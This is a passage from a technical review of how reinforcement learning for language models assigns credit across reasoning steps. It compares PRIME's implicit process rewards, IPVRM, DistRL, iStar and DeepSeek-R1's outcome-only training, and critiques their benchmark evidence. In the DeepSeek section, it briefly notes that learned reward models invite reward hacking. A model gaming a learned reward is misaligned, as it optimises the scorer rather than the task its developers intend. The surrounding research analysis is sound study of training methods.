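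Adding PRIME also helped other algorithms. After 240 steps, it raised the average from 36.0% to 37.8% for REINFORCE, from 36.1% to 37.8% for GRPO and from 35.8% to 39.4% for PPO. PRIME improved the average in all four comparisons, so its lead is unlikely to be just the result of a lucky run.

### Against VinePPO and on longer chains

Cui and colleagues also compared PRIME with VinePPO by training RhoMath 1.1B on MATH for 96 steps. PRIME took 1.22 hours and reached an accuracy of 18.8%, while VinePPO took 13.94 hours and reached 18.4%. The accuracies differ by only two problems out of 500, so the methods learned about equally well per step, but PRIME's steps were 11 times faster.

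This comparison is strong evidence about training speed. It doesn't show that either method assigned credit well, because it didn't include an outcome-only run, which would have been faster still. Both models were also still improving when training stopped.

Cui and colleagues tested PRIME on long reasoning chains by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used the published settings of DeepScaleR, an earlier project that trained the same model on outcome rewards. PRIME raised the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.9% to 52.0% in 330 steps. On AIME 2024 it reached 32.1%, while the first stage of DeepScaleR had reached 33.9% in 1,040 steps. PRIME used about 447 GPU-hours and that first stage about 600, though on different processors. An outcome-only run stopped at the same step would have been a better comparison. PRIME's relative overhead fell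 to about 18% because generating the long responses took up more of the training time.

PRIME also worked without the initial fine-tuning. When training started from base models, the 7-billion-parameter policy outperformed Qwen's instruction-tuned version within 32 steps, and a 32-billion-parameter policy did so within 16. The gains levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because the responses had become less varied.

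### Keeping the PRM up to date

To test whether the PRM needs to keep learning, Cui and colleagues trained a separate one in advance on 500,000 extra responses from Llama and Qwen models. In one run they froze it, and in another they kept updating it on the policy's rollouts. They measured the PRM's accuracy by pairing correct and incorrect responses and checking whether it scored the correct one higher.

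The frozen PRM started with high accuracy but became steadily less accurate as the policy changed. The updated PRM became more accurate, and the policy trained with it scored higher on the benchmarks. The best policy came from PRIME's default, in which the PRM starts as a plain copy of the fine-tuned model and learns only from the policy's rollouts. Cui and colleagues suspect that the extra responses hurt because they came from other models.

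The result is good evidence that an implicit PRM used in this way must keep learning. It also fits the analysis of the credit formula better than it fits the shaping argument. With true potential-based shaping, an outdated PRM could slow learning but could not make a bad response worth more than a good one. In PRIME, the policy can gain reward by raising a whole-response score that is wrong, so the PRM has to be updated as the policy changes.

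Updating the PRM doesn't make its token rewards match the current policy's chances of success. The soft-value identity still averages over continuations from the reference model, which in the main experiment is the policy before reinforcement learning. Using the current policy as the reference should reduce this mismatch, but when Cui and colleagues tried it, the training rewards were similar.

### A better reward than value

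An implicit PRM can supply either rewards or a baseline. Cui and colleagues compared the two uses by training four versions of REINFORCE. They omitted the average token reward $b_i$, which also removed the length term. The last column excludes AIME, where a 10-point difference is only three problems.

| What the PRM or critic does | Credit for token $t$ | Average | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
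| Nothing | $R$ | 36.0% | 40.8% |
| Ordinary critic as baseline | $R-V(s_t)$ | 35.8% | 40.2% |
| Implicit PRM as baseline | $R-q_{t-1}$ | 36.6% | 40.0% |
| Implicit PRM as reward | $R+r_\phi(x,y)-q_{t-1}$ | 37.8% | 42.9% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models. The formulas in the second column allow a more specific reading. The last two versions differ only by $r_\phi(x,y)$, a learned score for the whole response that is the same for every token. Adding it raised the average by 1.2 points, or by 2.9 with AIME excluded. Using the prefix score alone, the only part of the formula that varies from token to token, had little or no effect.

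The prefix score is a poor baseline for a reward of 0 or 1, so this isn't a fair test of finer credit in general. The score starts at zero on every problem, however easy. With a perfect PRM in the running example, it rises only to 0.041 after A, although the chance of success rises from 0.35 to 0.8. Subtracting it therefore barely changes the reward. A rescaled prefix score might have worked better.

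Cui and colleagues show that PRIME improves on outcome rewards, but not that step-level credit causes the improvement. An experiment could test this by adding $r_\phi(x,y)$ to the outcome reward and giving every token of a response the same credit, as RLOO does. If this version did as well as PRIME, the gain would come from having a second, learned score for the whole response. If PRIME did better, the prefix score would explain some of the gain, provided that the length term wasn't responsible. Cui and colleagues varied the PRM's starting point, size, loss, reference model and updating, as well as the algorithm that used its rewards, but they never tested adding only the whole-response score.

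### Results from other groups

In *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran PRIME and GRPO for 432 steps on a model that initially averaged 27.6% on a similar set of seven benchmarks. GRPO reached 32.3% and PRIME 33.4%. Both scores are well below the results in Cui and colleagues' paper, so the two set-ups probably differed in important ways. PRIME's lead of 1.1 points came mostly from MATH, where it scored 72.2% to GRPO's 66.4%. On the other six benchmarks its lead averaged 0.3 points, and it was slightly behind on OlympiadBench and both programming tests.

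Wu and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune PRIME carefully. They also found that the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its choices are, collapsed during training with PRIME.

Their main objection to PRIME is that its average token reward pools tokens from every position in the other responses, which they argue biases the advantage. They instead compare each token only with tokens at the same position. In one ablation, they kept PRIME's pooling but replaced the trained PRM with the policy, so that each token's reward was the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model. Accuracy fell from 35.6% at step 120 to 11.4% at step 160, and response length became erratic. When they compared tokens at the same position and also scored whole prefixes, training did not collapse for at least 596 steps. This is a reason to worry about the pooled average,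 though a PRM trained on outcomes might not have failed in the same way.

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar log-ratio as a control. They isolated the part of an update that reweighting whole responses can't produce, where any finer credit must appear, and compared its direction with a separate estimate of the accuracy gradient. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, rewards from sampled continuations scored 0.84 and the log-ratio scored −0.01. The log-ratio again came from the policy, not from a trained PRM, so the result isn't direct evidence against PRIME. Running the same test on PRIME's PRM would measure any finer credit it provides, which PRIME's benchmark results can't isolate.

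The baseline results for verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, include a small comparison of PPO and PRIME. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 36.4% on GSM8K before training, 56.7% after PPO and 58.7% after PRIME. The difference between the two methods is about 26 of the 1,319 test problems. The comparison is only partly independent, because PRIME's developers had their code added to verl.

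### The trouble with Qwen2.5-Math

PRIME's main results depend on a model that can improve even with uninformative rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate that followed, notes that the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

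The review describes three competing explanations. The first is that PPO's clipping amplifies the model's existing habits, in this case code-style reasoning. The second is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third is that strong models from any family can improve under random rewards, and that the effect of clipping is too small to matter.

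Later work has not settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because MATH's training and validation problems are so similar. It also describes the main effect of clipped training under random rewards as a change in the policy's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour by itself, which some random updates then reinforce.

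The rise from 28.8% to 43.9% is weak evidence of the quality of PRIME's rewards, because some of it might have happened with random rewards. PRIME's lead over RLOO is more informative, because both runs started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same outcome labels.

Even that comparison doesn't establish that PRIME's extra reward identifies good steps. If Qwen2.5-Math improves whenever training makes it more decisive, the reward could help just by lowering entropy, and Wu and colleagues did see PRIME's entropy collapse. PRIME's largest lead at step 240, 5 points, is also on MATH-500, the benchmark most suspected of contamination. On the two programming benchmarks, where the contamination of MATH shouldn't matter, the leads are 2.8 and 0.8 points. Shuffling the PRM's token rewards within each response, or replacing its whole-response scores with random numbers of similar size, would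 have tested for such an effect.

Results on other model families would help more. Cui and colleagues used Qwen models in all their direct comparisons between PRIME and outcome-only training. Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on that model their method beat GRPO and PRIME by the same 6.7%, which implies that PRIME did no better than GRPO.

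## Later tests and revisions of implicit rewards

The implicit PRM in PRIME could fail in two ways. A log-ratio might score text poorly whatever the training data, or it might score whole responses well but divide the credit badly among their steps. Later papers examined both possibilities, and another adapted the method to agents that act over many turns.

### Why log-ratio rewards depend on wording

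In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with *explicit* ones that start from the same language model. An explicit model adds an output layer, a learned vector $u$. The network converts the problem and response into a list of numbers $h$, its *hidden representation* of the text, and the reward is $u\cdot h$. The researchers trained both kinds of model on the same preferred and rejected responses with the DPO loss. Earlier studies had found that implicit models rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than explicit ones, which is puzzling because the two differ so little.

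Razin and colleagues calculated how a single training update changes the reward of some other response. To simplify the algebra, they held the hidden representations fixed. Training then changes only $u$ in the explicit model, and only the final matrix that produces token probabilities in the implicit one. If the preferred and rejected responses have representations $h^+$ and $h^-$, the explicit reward of another response with representation $\bar h$ changes in proportion to

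$$\bar h\cdot(h^+-h^-).$$

The formula doesn't contain the tokens themselves. If "certainly" and "yes" have similar representations, teaching the model to prefer "yes" to "no" also raises the reward for "certainly".

In an implicit model, the change depends on comparisons between each token $a$ of the other response and each token $b$ of the training responses. For a token $b$ in the preferred response, the comparison has the weight

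$$\rho=\mathbf 1[a=b]-p(a)-p'(b)+\sum_v p(v)\,p'(v),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the positions of $b$ and $a$. This weight multiplies the similarity of the two contexts. Suppose that in both places the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and one other word 0.1. The weight is +0.42 for another "yes" but −0.48 for "certainly". Making "yes" more likely takes probability from its competitors, and a good synonym is often the strongest competitor.

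Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token responses, an implicit reward model with fixed representations ranks pairs of unseen tokens with exactly 50% accuracy, however long it trains, because training never changes those tokens' rows in the output matrix. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representations already separate good responses from bad.

### Tests with new wording and new subjects

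In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained four small language models to prefer replies that agree with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", to replies that disagree. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original replies perfectly. When the replies used different words, such as "certainly" and "nope", the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. Guessing would score 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the new replies backwards, as expected from the negative weights. Training changed all the parameters, so the result doesn't depend on the fixed-representation assumption. But the training data contained only four replies of each kind, which made it unusually easy for the models to rely on particular words.

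The researchers then used ordinary preference data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy at ranking pairs.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
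| Mathematics | New responses from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. After training on chat, they were clearly better than explicit models at judging mathematics and code. The fifth row is the most relevant to reasoning and the most surprising. Implicit models scored 73.7% on that mathematics test after training on chat, but much lower after training on mathematics. They could have learned word-level cues from the training dataset that fail on the test dataset. Razin and colleagues count the test as a change of wording, though the problems and solutions also differ.

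### Explanations that failed

Some researchers had blamed the implicit model's double role of scoring answers and generating them. Training raises the reward of a right answer by making that answer more probable, so the model seems to need to learn to write right answers, which can be harder than recognizing them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it wrote no valid cycles.

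They also proved that an implicit model can separate all right answers from all wrong ones by a reward margin $\delta$ while the probability of writing a right answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so right answers that are rare enough to begin with stay rare. The earlier conclusion still holds for problems the reference model can already solve, where accurate rewards for every possible response would make the model almost always right.

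Implicit rewards use the representation at every token, while explicit rewards use only the last token's. This difference does not seem to explain the gap, which remained when the researchers trained explicit models on the representations at all positions. The gap also remained when they dropped the reference model from the implicit reward.

### Whether the objection reaches PRIME

These tests scored only complete responses, and Razin and colleagues leave step scores to later work. The same mechanism should affect steps, because a whole-response reward is the sum of the token rewards. Step scores could even be less reliable, since errors that cancel over a long response may not cancel within a single step.

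PRIME's online updates partly address the objection. Its PRM trains on the policy's latest rollouts, so the wording of the next batch is mostly familiar, but the updates don't change how the PRM generalizes. If the policy finds a new way to phrase a good step, an update on the old phrasing can lower the reward for the new one, and the PRM can correct this only after rollouts with the new phrasing succeed. This may matter little in mathematics, where implicit and explicit models did equally well on new responses from the training dataset. A fair test would be to run PRIME with an explicit reward model that trains on the same rollouts.

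### Equal totals, opposite steps

Gao and colleagues object to the training target instead. Training constrains only the total reward of a response, but PRIME and step-checking programs use the rewards of its parts. Suppose the training data for the running example contain a correct solution that starts with A and a wrong one that starts with B. If we ignore the filler, two reward models with $\beta=1$ could score these solutions as follows.

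| | Step A | Rest of right solution | Total | Step B | Rest of wrong solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +0.69 | 0 | +0.69 | −0.41 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Model 2 | −0.92 | +1.61 | +0.69 | +0.18 | −0.59 | −0.41 |

Model 1 opens with A half the time, and Model 2 only 10% of the time. Their totals for each full response match, so they have the same training loss under either cross-entropy or DPO, even though Model 1 is more likely to open with A than B and Model 2 is more likely to open with B.

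More data could distinguish the models. Model 2 makes one particular ending after A five times as likely, so it must make other endings less likely, including right ones. Enough sampled solutions would reveal this, so unlimited data and the cross-entropy loss would in principle determine the credit for each step. Gao and colleagues trained on one right and one wrong solution per problem, far too few to determine that credit from any single problem, so the step scores depend on how the model generalizes from other problems.

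### Training on every prefix

The *Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model* (IPVRM) keeps the log-ratio but applies the loss to every prefix. It first divides the prefix score $q_t$ by the number of tokens so far to get $\bar v_t=q_t/t$.

The loss averages $-\log\sigma(\bar v_t-m)$ over all prefixes of a correct solution, and $-\log(1-\sigma(\bar v_t+m))$ over all prefixes of an incorrect one. The margin $m$ is 5, and $\beta$ is 10, up from 0.05 in earlier implicit PRMs.

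Every prefix of a right solution gets a good label, even if it contains a mistake that the solution later repairs. This makes sense if the label is meant to reflect the prefix's chance of success rather than its correctness. Each solution is one sampled continuation of each of its prefixes, so over many rollouts a prefix that ends with A gets a good label 80% of the time. With no margin and unfiltered rollouts, the loss would be lowest when $\sigma(\bar v_t)$ equalled the success rate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this no longer holds with the margin and the balanced pairs, so they treat the score as a ranking of prefixes.

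The log-ratio form causes another problem that they don't discuss. Suppose A is a single token and $\bar v_t$ after it is 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance of success. A hundred tokens of filler don't change that chance, so $\bar v_t$ should still be 1.39 after them, which would require the log-ratios to total about 140. But log-ratios average zero or less over the reference model's own continuations, the same constraint that caps rewards for right answers. The total therefore stays at or below 1.39 on average, and $\bar v_t$ falls to about 0.014 or less. IPVRM may order prefixes of similar length well, but it can't represent a steady chance of success over ordinary text.

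### Finding the wrong step

Gao and colleagues tested error detection on ProcessBench. The table gives average F1 scores, along with those of Q-RM, an explicit token-level reward model.

| Base model | Earlier implicit PRM | IPVRM | Q-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

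IPVRM finds errors better than the earlier method on all four models, though the lead is only 3.4 points on the largest. The solutions in ProcessBench are formatted differently from the training data, so the test may partly measure resistance to the kind of surface changes Razin and colleagues studied. Most of the gain comes from training on prefixes, since the 0.6-billion-parameter model still scored 37.0 without the margin.

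These figures come from scoring each step by its own tokens alone. When the researchers instead scored the whole prefix up to the end of the step, which is closer to the training target, IPVRM's score fell from 39.1 to 32.1. That result is hard to reconcile with their claim that the model is now trained on exactly what it later supplies. Even 45.6 is modest compared with other PRMs' results. FreePRM, which also learns from final answers, scored 53.0 with a different base model.

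The results were different in tests of choosing among finished solutions. On two mathematics benchmarks, IPVRM raised average accuracy from 25.1% to 28.1% for the smallest Qwen model but only from 46.7% to 46.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Giving early prefixes more weight in the loss improved error detection, and giving late ones more weight improved the choice of answers. The end of a solution provides more evidence about whether its answer is right, so a model can choose well even if it ignores the earlier steps.

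### Scoring tokens the policy did not write

Sampling a continuation shows what followed one particular choice. An implicit PRM gives a probability for every possible next token in a single pass, so it can also score the alternatives. Gao and colleagues use this in *distribution-level reinforcement learning*, or DistRL. At each position, it gives a candidate token $y'$ the advantage

$$A(s_t,y')=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y'\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid s_t)},$$

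where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the rollouts. Suppose the policy opens with B, and the PRM resembles Model 1 in the earlier example. Treating each step as one token, A gets $10\log 2=+6.9$ and B gets $10\log\tfrac23=-4.1$ before rescaling. The policy then learns to favour A even though this rollout never tried it. A PRM like Model 2 would push the policy the other way in every rollout, so unreliable step scores could do more harm here than in ordinary training.

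DistRL's extra update covers only tokens with a probability of at least 0.1. On average, 1.33 tokens per position meet this threshold and together hold 96% of the probability, so the update matters mainly where the policy spreads its probability over several tokens. If the update included every token, its first gradient step would be exactly a step that reduces the KL divergence from the policy to the PRM. DistRL therefore trains the policy to imitate the PRM. The tokens the policy sampled also receive GRPO's outcome credit, plus a discounted sum of the PRM's current and later scores.

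The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem.

| Base model | GRPO | PRIME | GRPO with IPVRM | DistRL with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

PRIME beat GRPO on both Qwen models and lost to it on both Llama models. The Llama models hardly improved under any method, so their results are weak evidence, but they fit the earlier finding that PRIME did no better than GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B. IPVRM's clearest gains are also on Qwen. Gao and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, so the half-point differences on Llama are impossible to interpret.

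They also checked whether the token scores predict success. They stopped solutions to MATH problems at random points, took the five most likely next tokens, and completed the solution once from each. Across 2,500 completions, the accumulated prefix score had some predictive power (AUC 0.64, where 0.5 is chance). The single token's score had a correlation of 0.02 with the outcome, which is indistinguishable from zero at this sample size.

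Gao and colleagues reply, with some justification, that one token seldom decides a long solution. If a token typically changed the chance of success by 5 percentage points, even perfect scores would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with single outcomes. But a sample of 2,500 would easily detect a correlation of that size, so either the typical effect is much smaller or the scores fail to capture most of it. They call the scores a local signal that draws the policy towards text the PRM scores highly, and don't present them as estimates of each token's effect.

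On Llama-3.2-1B, IPVRM's accuracy soon fell towards chance when it was kept up to date by simply training on each new batch, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen PRM. The likely cause is imbalance, since an easy problem yields mostly right answers and a hard one mostly wrong answers. The researchers fixed this by adjusting the threshold between right and wrong to the policy's success rate on each problem and by giving the rarer outcome more weight. On Qwen3-0.6B with DistRL, replacing the earlier implicit PRM with IPVRM raised average accuracy from 14.7% to 15.4%, and the balancing raised it to 16.7%. Balancing therefore accounted for nearly two thirds of the total gain, and it might help PRIME too.

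### iStar: one reward per turn

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied implicit rewards to agents. Its method, iStar, treats a whole turn as one step, including the agent's reasoning and the action that follows. It trains the PRM with the DPO loss on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better and one worse. Only the agent's own text counts towards the probabilities. The reference model is updated to the latest snapshot of the policy, whereas PRIME normally keeps its starting model as the reference. A turn's reward therefore measures how much more probable the turn is under the PRM than under the policy that produced it. If the probability of opening with A is 50% under the PRM, A earns a positive reward when its probability under the policy is 25% and a negative one when it is 60%.

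The evidence on rolling references is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a rolling reference raised DistRL's average from 15.2% to 16.7% on Qwen3-0.6B, while PRIME's developers saw little difference in training rewards. Liu and colleagues did not test the choice of reference separately.

For the policy update, iStar normalizes the outcomes within the group as GRPO does. It separately normalizes the implicit rewards of all turns in the group, then adds the two:

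$$A(a_t)=\frac{R-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}+\alpha\,\frac{r_\phi(a_t)-\mathrm{mean}(r_\phi)}{\mathrm{std}(r_\phi)},\qquad\alpha=1.$$

PRIME adds all later token rewards to each token's credit, which mostly cancels the differences between steps. iStar gives each turn only its own implicit reward. The next table shows the running example with its three parts as turns, assuming a perfect PRM at $\beta=0.05$ and the representative group of twenty.

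| Rollout | GRPO credit for every step | iStar credit for first step | For filler | For the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right answer | +1.36 | +1.99 | +1.88 | +1.91 |
| A, wrong answer | −0.73 | −0.11 | −0.21 | −2.80 |
| B, right answer | +1.36 | +1.81 | +1.88 | +2.09 |
| B, wrong answer | −0.73 | −0.29 | −0.21 | −2.62 |

iStar almost stops penalizing A for a later mistake and puts most of the blame on the ending. It still rewards B after a lucky finish. Failed endings also drag down the average implicit reward, so every earlier step gets a bonus of about half a point when iStar subtracts that average. The bonus adds noise without adding signal, and the noise scale comes out at 10.0, slightly worse than the 8.2 of outcome-only credit. A real PRM's rewards would have different sizes, so the example can't predict whether iStar helps in practice.

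Liu and colleagues justify their rewards by showing that the loss matches a standard preference model in which each attempt's total reward is the sum of its step rewards. This result follows directly from splitting a log-probability into turns. It doesn't show that each turn gets the right share of the total, so the objection about equal totals applies here too.

Implicit rewards can also misassign credit when the environment is random. Suppose an agent sends the same search query in two attempts, and only one results page contains the product it needs. The outcomes differ by chance, but training still attributes the difference to what the agent wrote afterwards. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows more generally that with random transitions, extra value terms fail to cancel, so the log-ratio no longer recovers the exact reward. Zhang therefore classes such ratios as proxies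 until someone checks them against sampled continuations or real interventions.

### iStar's results

Liu and colleagues trained agents on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle where it must push boxes onto targets. GiGPO, one of the baselines, compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. The table gives success rates.

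| Method | WebShop, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | VisualSokoban, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.5% | 10.4% | 14.1% |
| RLOO | 77.4% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | 74.2% | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 72.7% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 80.5% | 91.7% |

The 7B results average three runs, and the 1.5B results come from one. On the 7B model, iStar's 5-point lead over PRIME is about two and a half times its standard error, while its lead over GiGPO could be due to chance. The researchers left PRIME out of VisualSokoban because they considered its cross-entropy loss suitable only for yes-or-no outcomes. But PRIME's developers had already used that loss with fractional rewards for computer programs, and solving a Sokoban puzzle is itself a yes-or-no outcome.

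Comparisons between papers are even less reliable, because the set-up can affect results more than the choice of method. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites WebShop results of 66.1% for GRPO and 75.2% for GiGPO, whereas Liu and colleagues got 80.1% and 84.1% in their own runs with the same 7B model.

The third task was SOTOPIA, in which two language models hold a conversation and GPT-4o scores how well each achieves a private goal. A pairwise loss suits this task because it needs only a better and a worse attempt. On hard scenarios, adding iStar to GRPO raised the score of a Llama-3.1-8B agent from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a 0-to-10 scale are relative increases of about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues report them as 14%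 and 48%.

Their most useful experiment changed one part of iStar at a time, with a single run for each version.

| Version | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Puzzle's own step rewards added | not applicable | 87.5% |
| Implicit rewards merged into the outcome | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Implicit rewards for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Full iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

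The merged version adds the implicit rewards to the outcome before computing any advantage. This is close to a test that the PRIME experiments lacked, in which every step would share one learned score for the whole response. On WebShop, the merged version accounted for 4.7 points of the improvement, and giving each turn its own credit added another 7.8. This is the most direct evidence so far that implicit rewards can help by distinguishing steps.

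The run may have been lucky, since full iStar averaged 86.5% on WebShop over three runs. The two versions also give the implicit rewards very different weights. In VisualSokoban a solved puzzle earns 10 points, which could far outweigh log-ratios multiplied by 0.05 when the merged version adds the two. Full iStar rescales both to the same size before adding them. Repeating the merged version with rescaled rewards would show how much of the gain came from the extra weight.

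## The case for one reward per answer

Every method described so far adds extra continuations, a critic, step labels or a second model to the training program. Defenders of outcome-only training doubt that these additions are worthwhile, and their best evidence is a model that did very well without any of them.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model. The researchers trained a large base model without supervised fine-tuning, using GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit. A program rewarded right answers and correct formatting, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Training took 10,400 updates on 512 responses each, about 5.3 million in total. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses became much longer, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried other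 approaches, although the program did not specifically reward either behavior.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models but dropped them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a given step was correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. They also considered reward hacking inevitable with a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes compute and complicates the training pipeline. The models did help rank finished answers, but in DeepSeek's experiments that benefit didn't justify the extra compute during large-scale training.

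Monte Carlo tree search failed for different reasons. It splits an answer into parts and explores several ways to continue each one, guided by a value model. Text offers exponentially more continuations than chess, so the researchers capped how many the search could explore at each point, but this could trap it in a poor region. They also struggled to train a value model accurate enough to guide every step.

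Of these objections, only the one about compute applies to VinePPO. It can treat any stretch of text as a step, it never judges whether a step is correct, and it has no learned scorer to exploit. PRIME also avoids step labels, but it has a learned scorer and needs the repeated retraining that DeepSeek wanted to avoid. DeepSeek's caution about learned scorers had some basis in experience. When it trained the final R1 model, it used learned preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the second reinforcement learning stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

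R1-Zero shows that a large model can learn to reason at length despite the noise in outcome-only credit, given millions of responses, but not that finer credit would have been slower. DeepSeek gives no scores for its failed attempts and warns readers not to conclude that those approaches can't work.

The closest thing to a controlled test is a comparison of PPO and GRPO on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda=0.95$ and nearly as well at $\lambda=1$. But at $\lambda=1$ the critic is only a baseline, so both methods assign credit based only on the outcome. The poor result at $\lambda=0.95$ could come from the flaws in critic training that VC-PPO later fixed. DeepSeek also argues that a critic can't easily predict the outcome of a long solution, because the model may later revise what it has written. The possibility of revision does make prediction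 harder, but a value is by definition an average over such revisions.

Model size also matters. DeepSeek's early runs with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, while runs with 32 billion parameters or more did. Apart from VAPO, nearly all the direct evidence for finer credit comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it may not apply at the sizes where outcome-only training works best. At 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's outcome-only run on Qwen2.5 reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 updates. From the same base model, DAPO reached 50% without a critic and VAPO reached 60% with one. The training data and many settings differed, but the base model could clearly improve more than it did under DeepSeek's recipe.

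### What developers used in 2026

Individual technical reports from 2026 are more varied than the critic-free norm that Yang and colleagues found in their survey.

*Motif 3* (2026), the report on a language model of that name, describes how the developers first trained six specialist models with GRPO and then combined their skills in one student model by *on-policy distillation*. The student writes a response, the specialist for that subject computes the probability of each token, and the student learns to favour tokens to which the specialist assigns a higher probability than the student does. The developers switched off answer checking during distillation, so the student received a signal at every token but no outcome reward.

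*DIAL-OPD* (2026) calls on-policy distillation a standard component of post-training. It is most appealing on problems the student never solves, where GRPO has nothing to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the student can learn from these problems without solving them, but it needs a competent teacher and must be able to produce attempts in a usable format.

The distillation signal is a log-ratio like the implicit PRM's, with the teacher in place of the trained model and the student as the reference. Suppose a teacher opens the running example with A 90% of the time. The student gets $\log(0.90/0.25)=+1.28$ when it writes A and $\log(0.10/0.75)=-2.01$ when it writes B. This credit is useful whether or not the answer is right. But if the teacher also prefers one wording of the filler 90% of the time, the student gets +0.59 for that wording and −1.61 for the other, although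 neither affects the answer. Distillation gives credit for resembling the teacher, which is a good guide to success only where the teacher's habits affect the answer.

DeepSeek's results show how much a teacher model can help. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% with reinforcement learning, while the same model reached 72.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on text that R1 had helped to produce. This favours dense signals when a better model already exists. It doesn't count against using outcome rewards to create that better model, since both R1 and the Motif specialists got their skills from GRPO.

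Some agent developers have returned to critics. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained with PPO, a critic and extra rewards for particular turns. *T1* (2026), which covers agents that work in a computer terminal, also uses PPO, with a critic as large as the policy and dense rewards in the main training run. However, it sets $\lambda=1$, so a critic listed in a report may serve only as a better baseline.

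OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable account of how they assign credit when they train their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models learned from outcome rewards alone, from step rewards or from teacher models.

### Are outcome labels enough in theory?

Developers could be right to avoid step labels even if GRPO uses outcome labels badly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study how much information the labels themselves contain. They consider a fixed set of $n$ solutions written by an old policy. The data include a reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total reward for each solution under outcome supervision.

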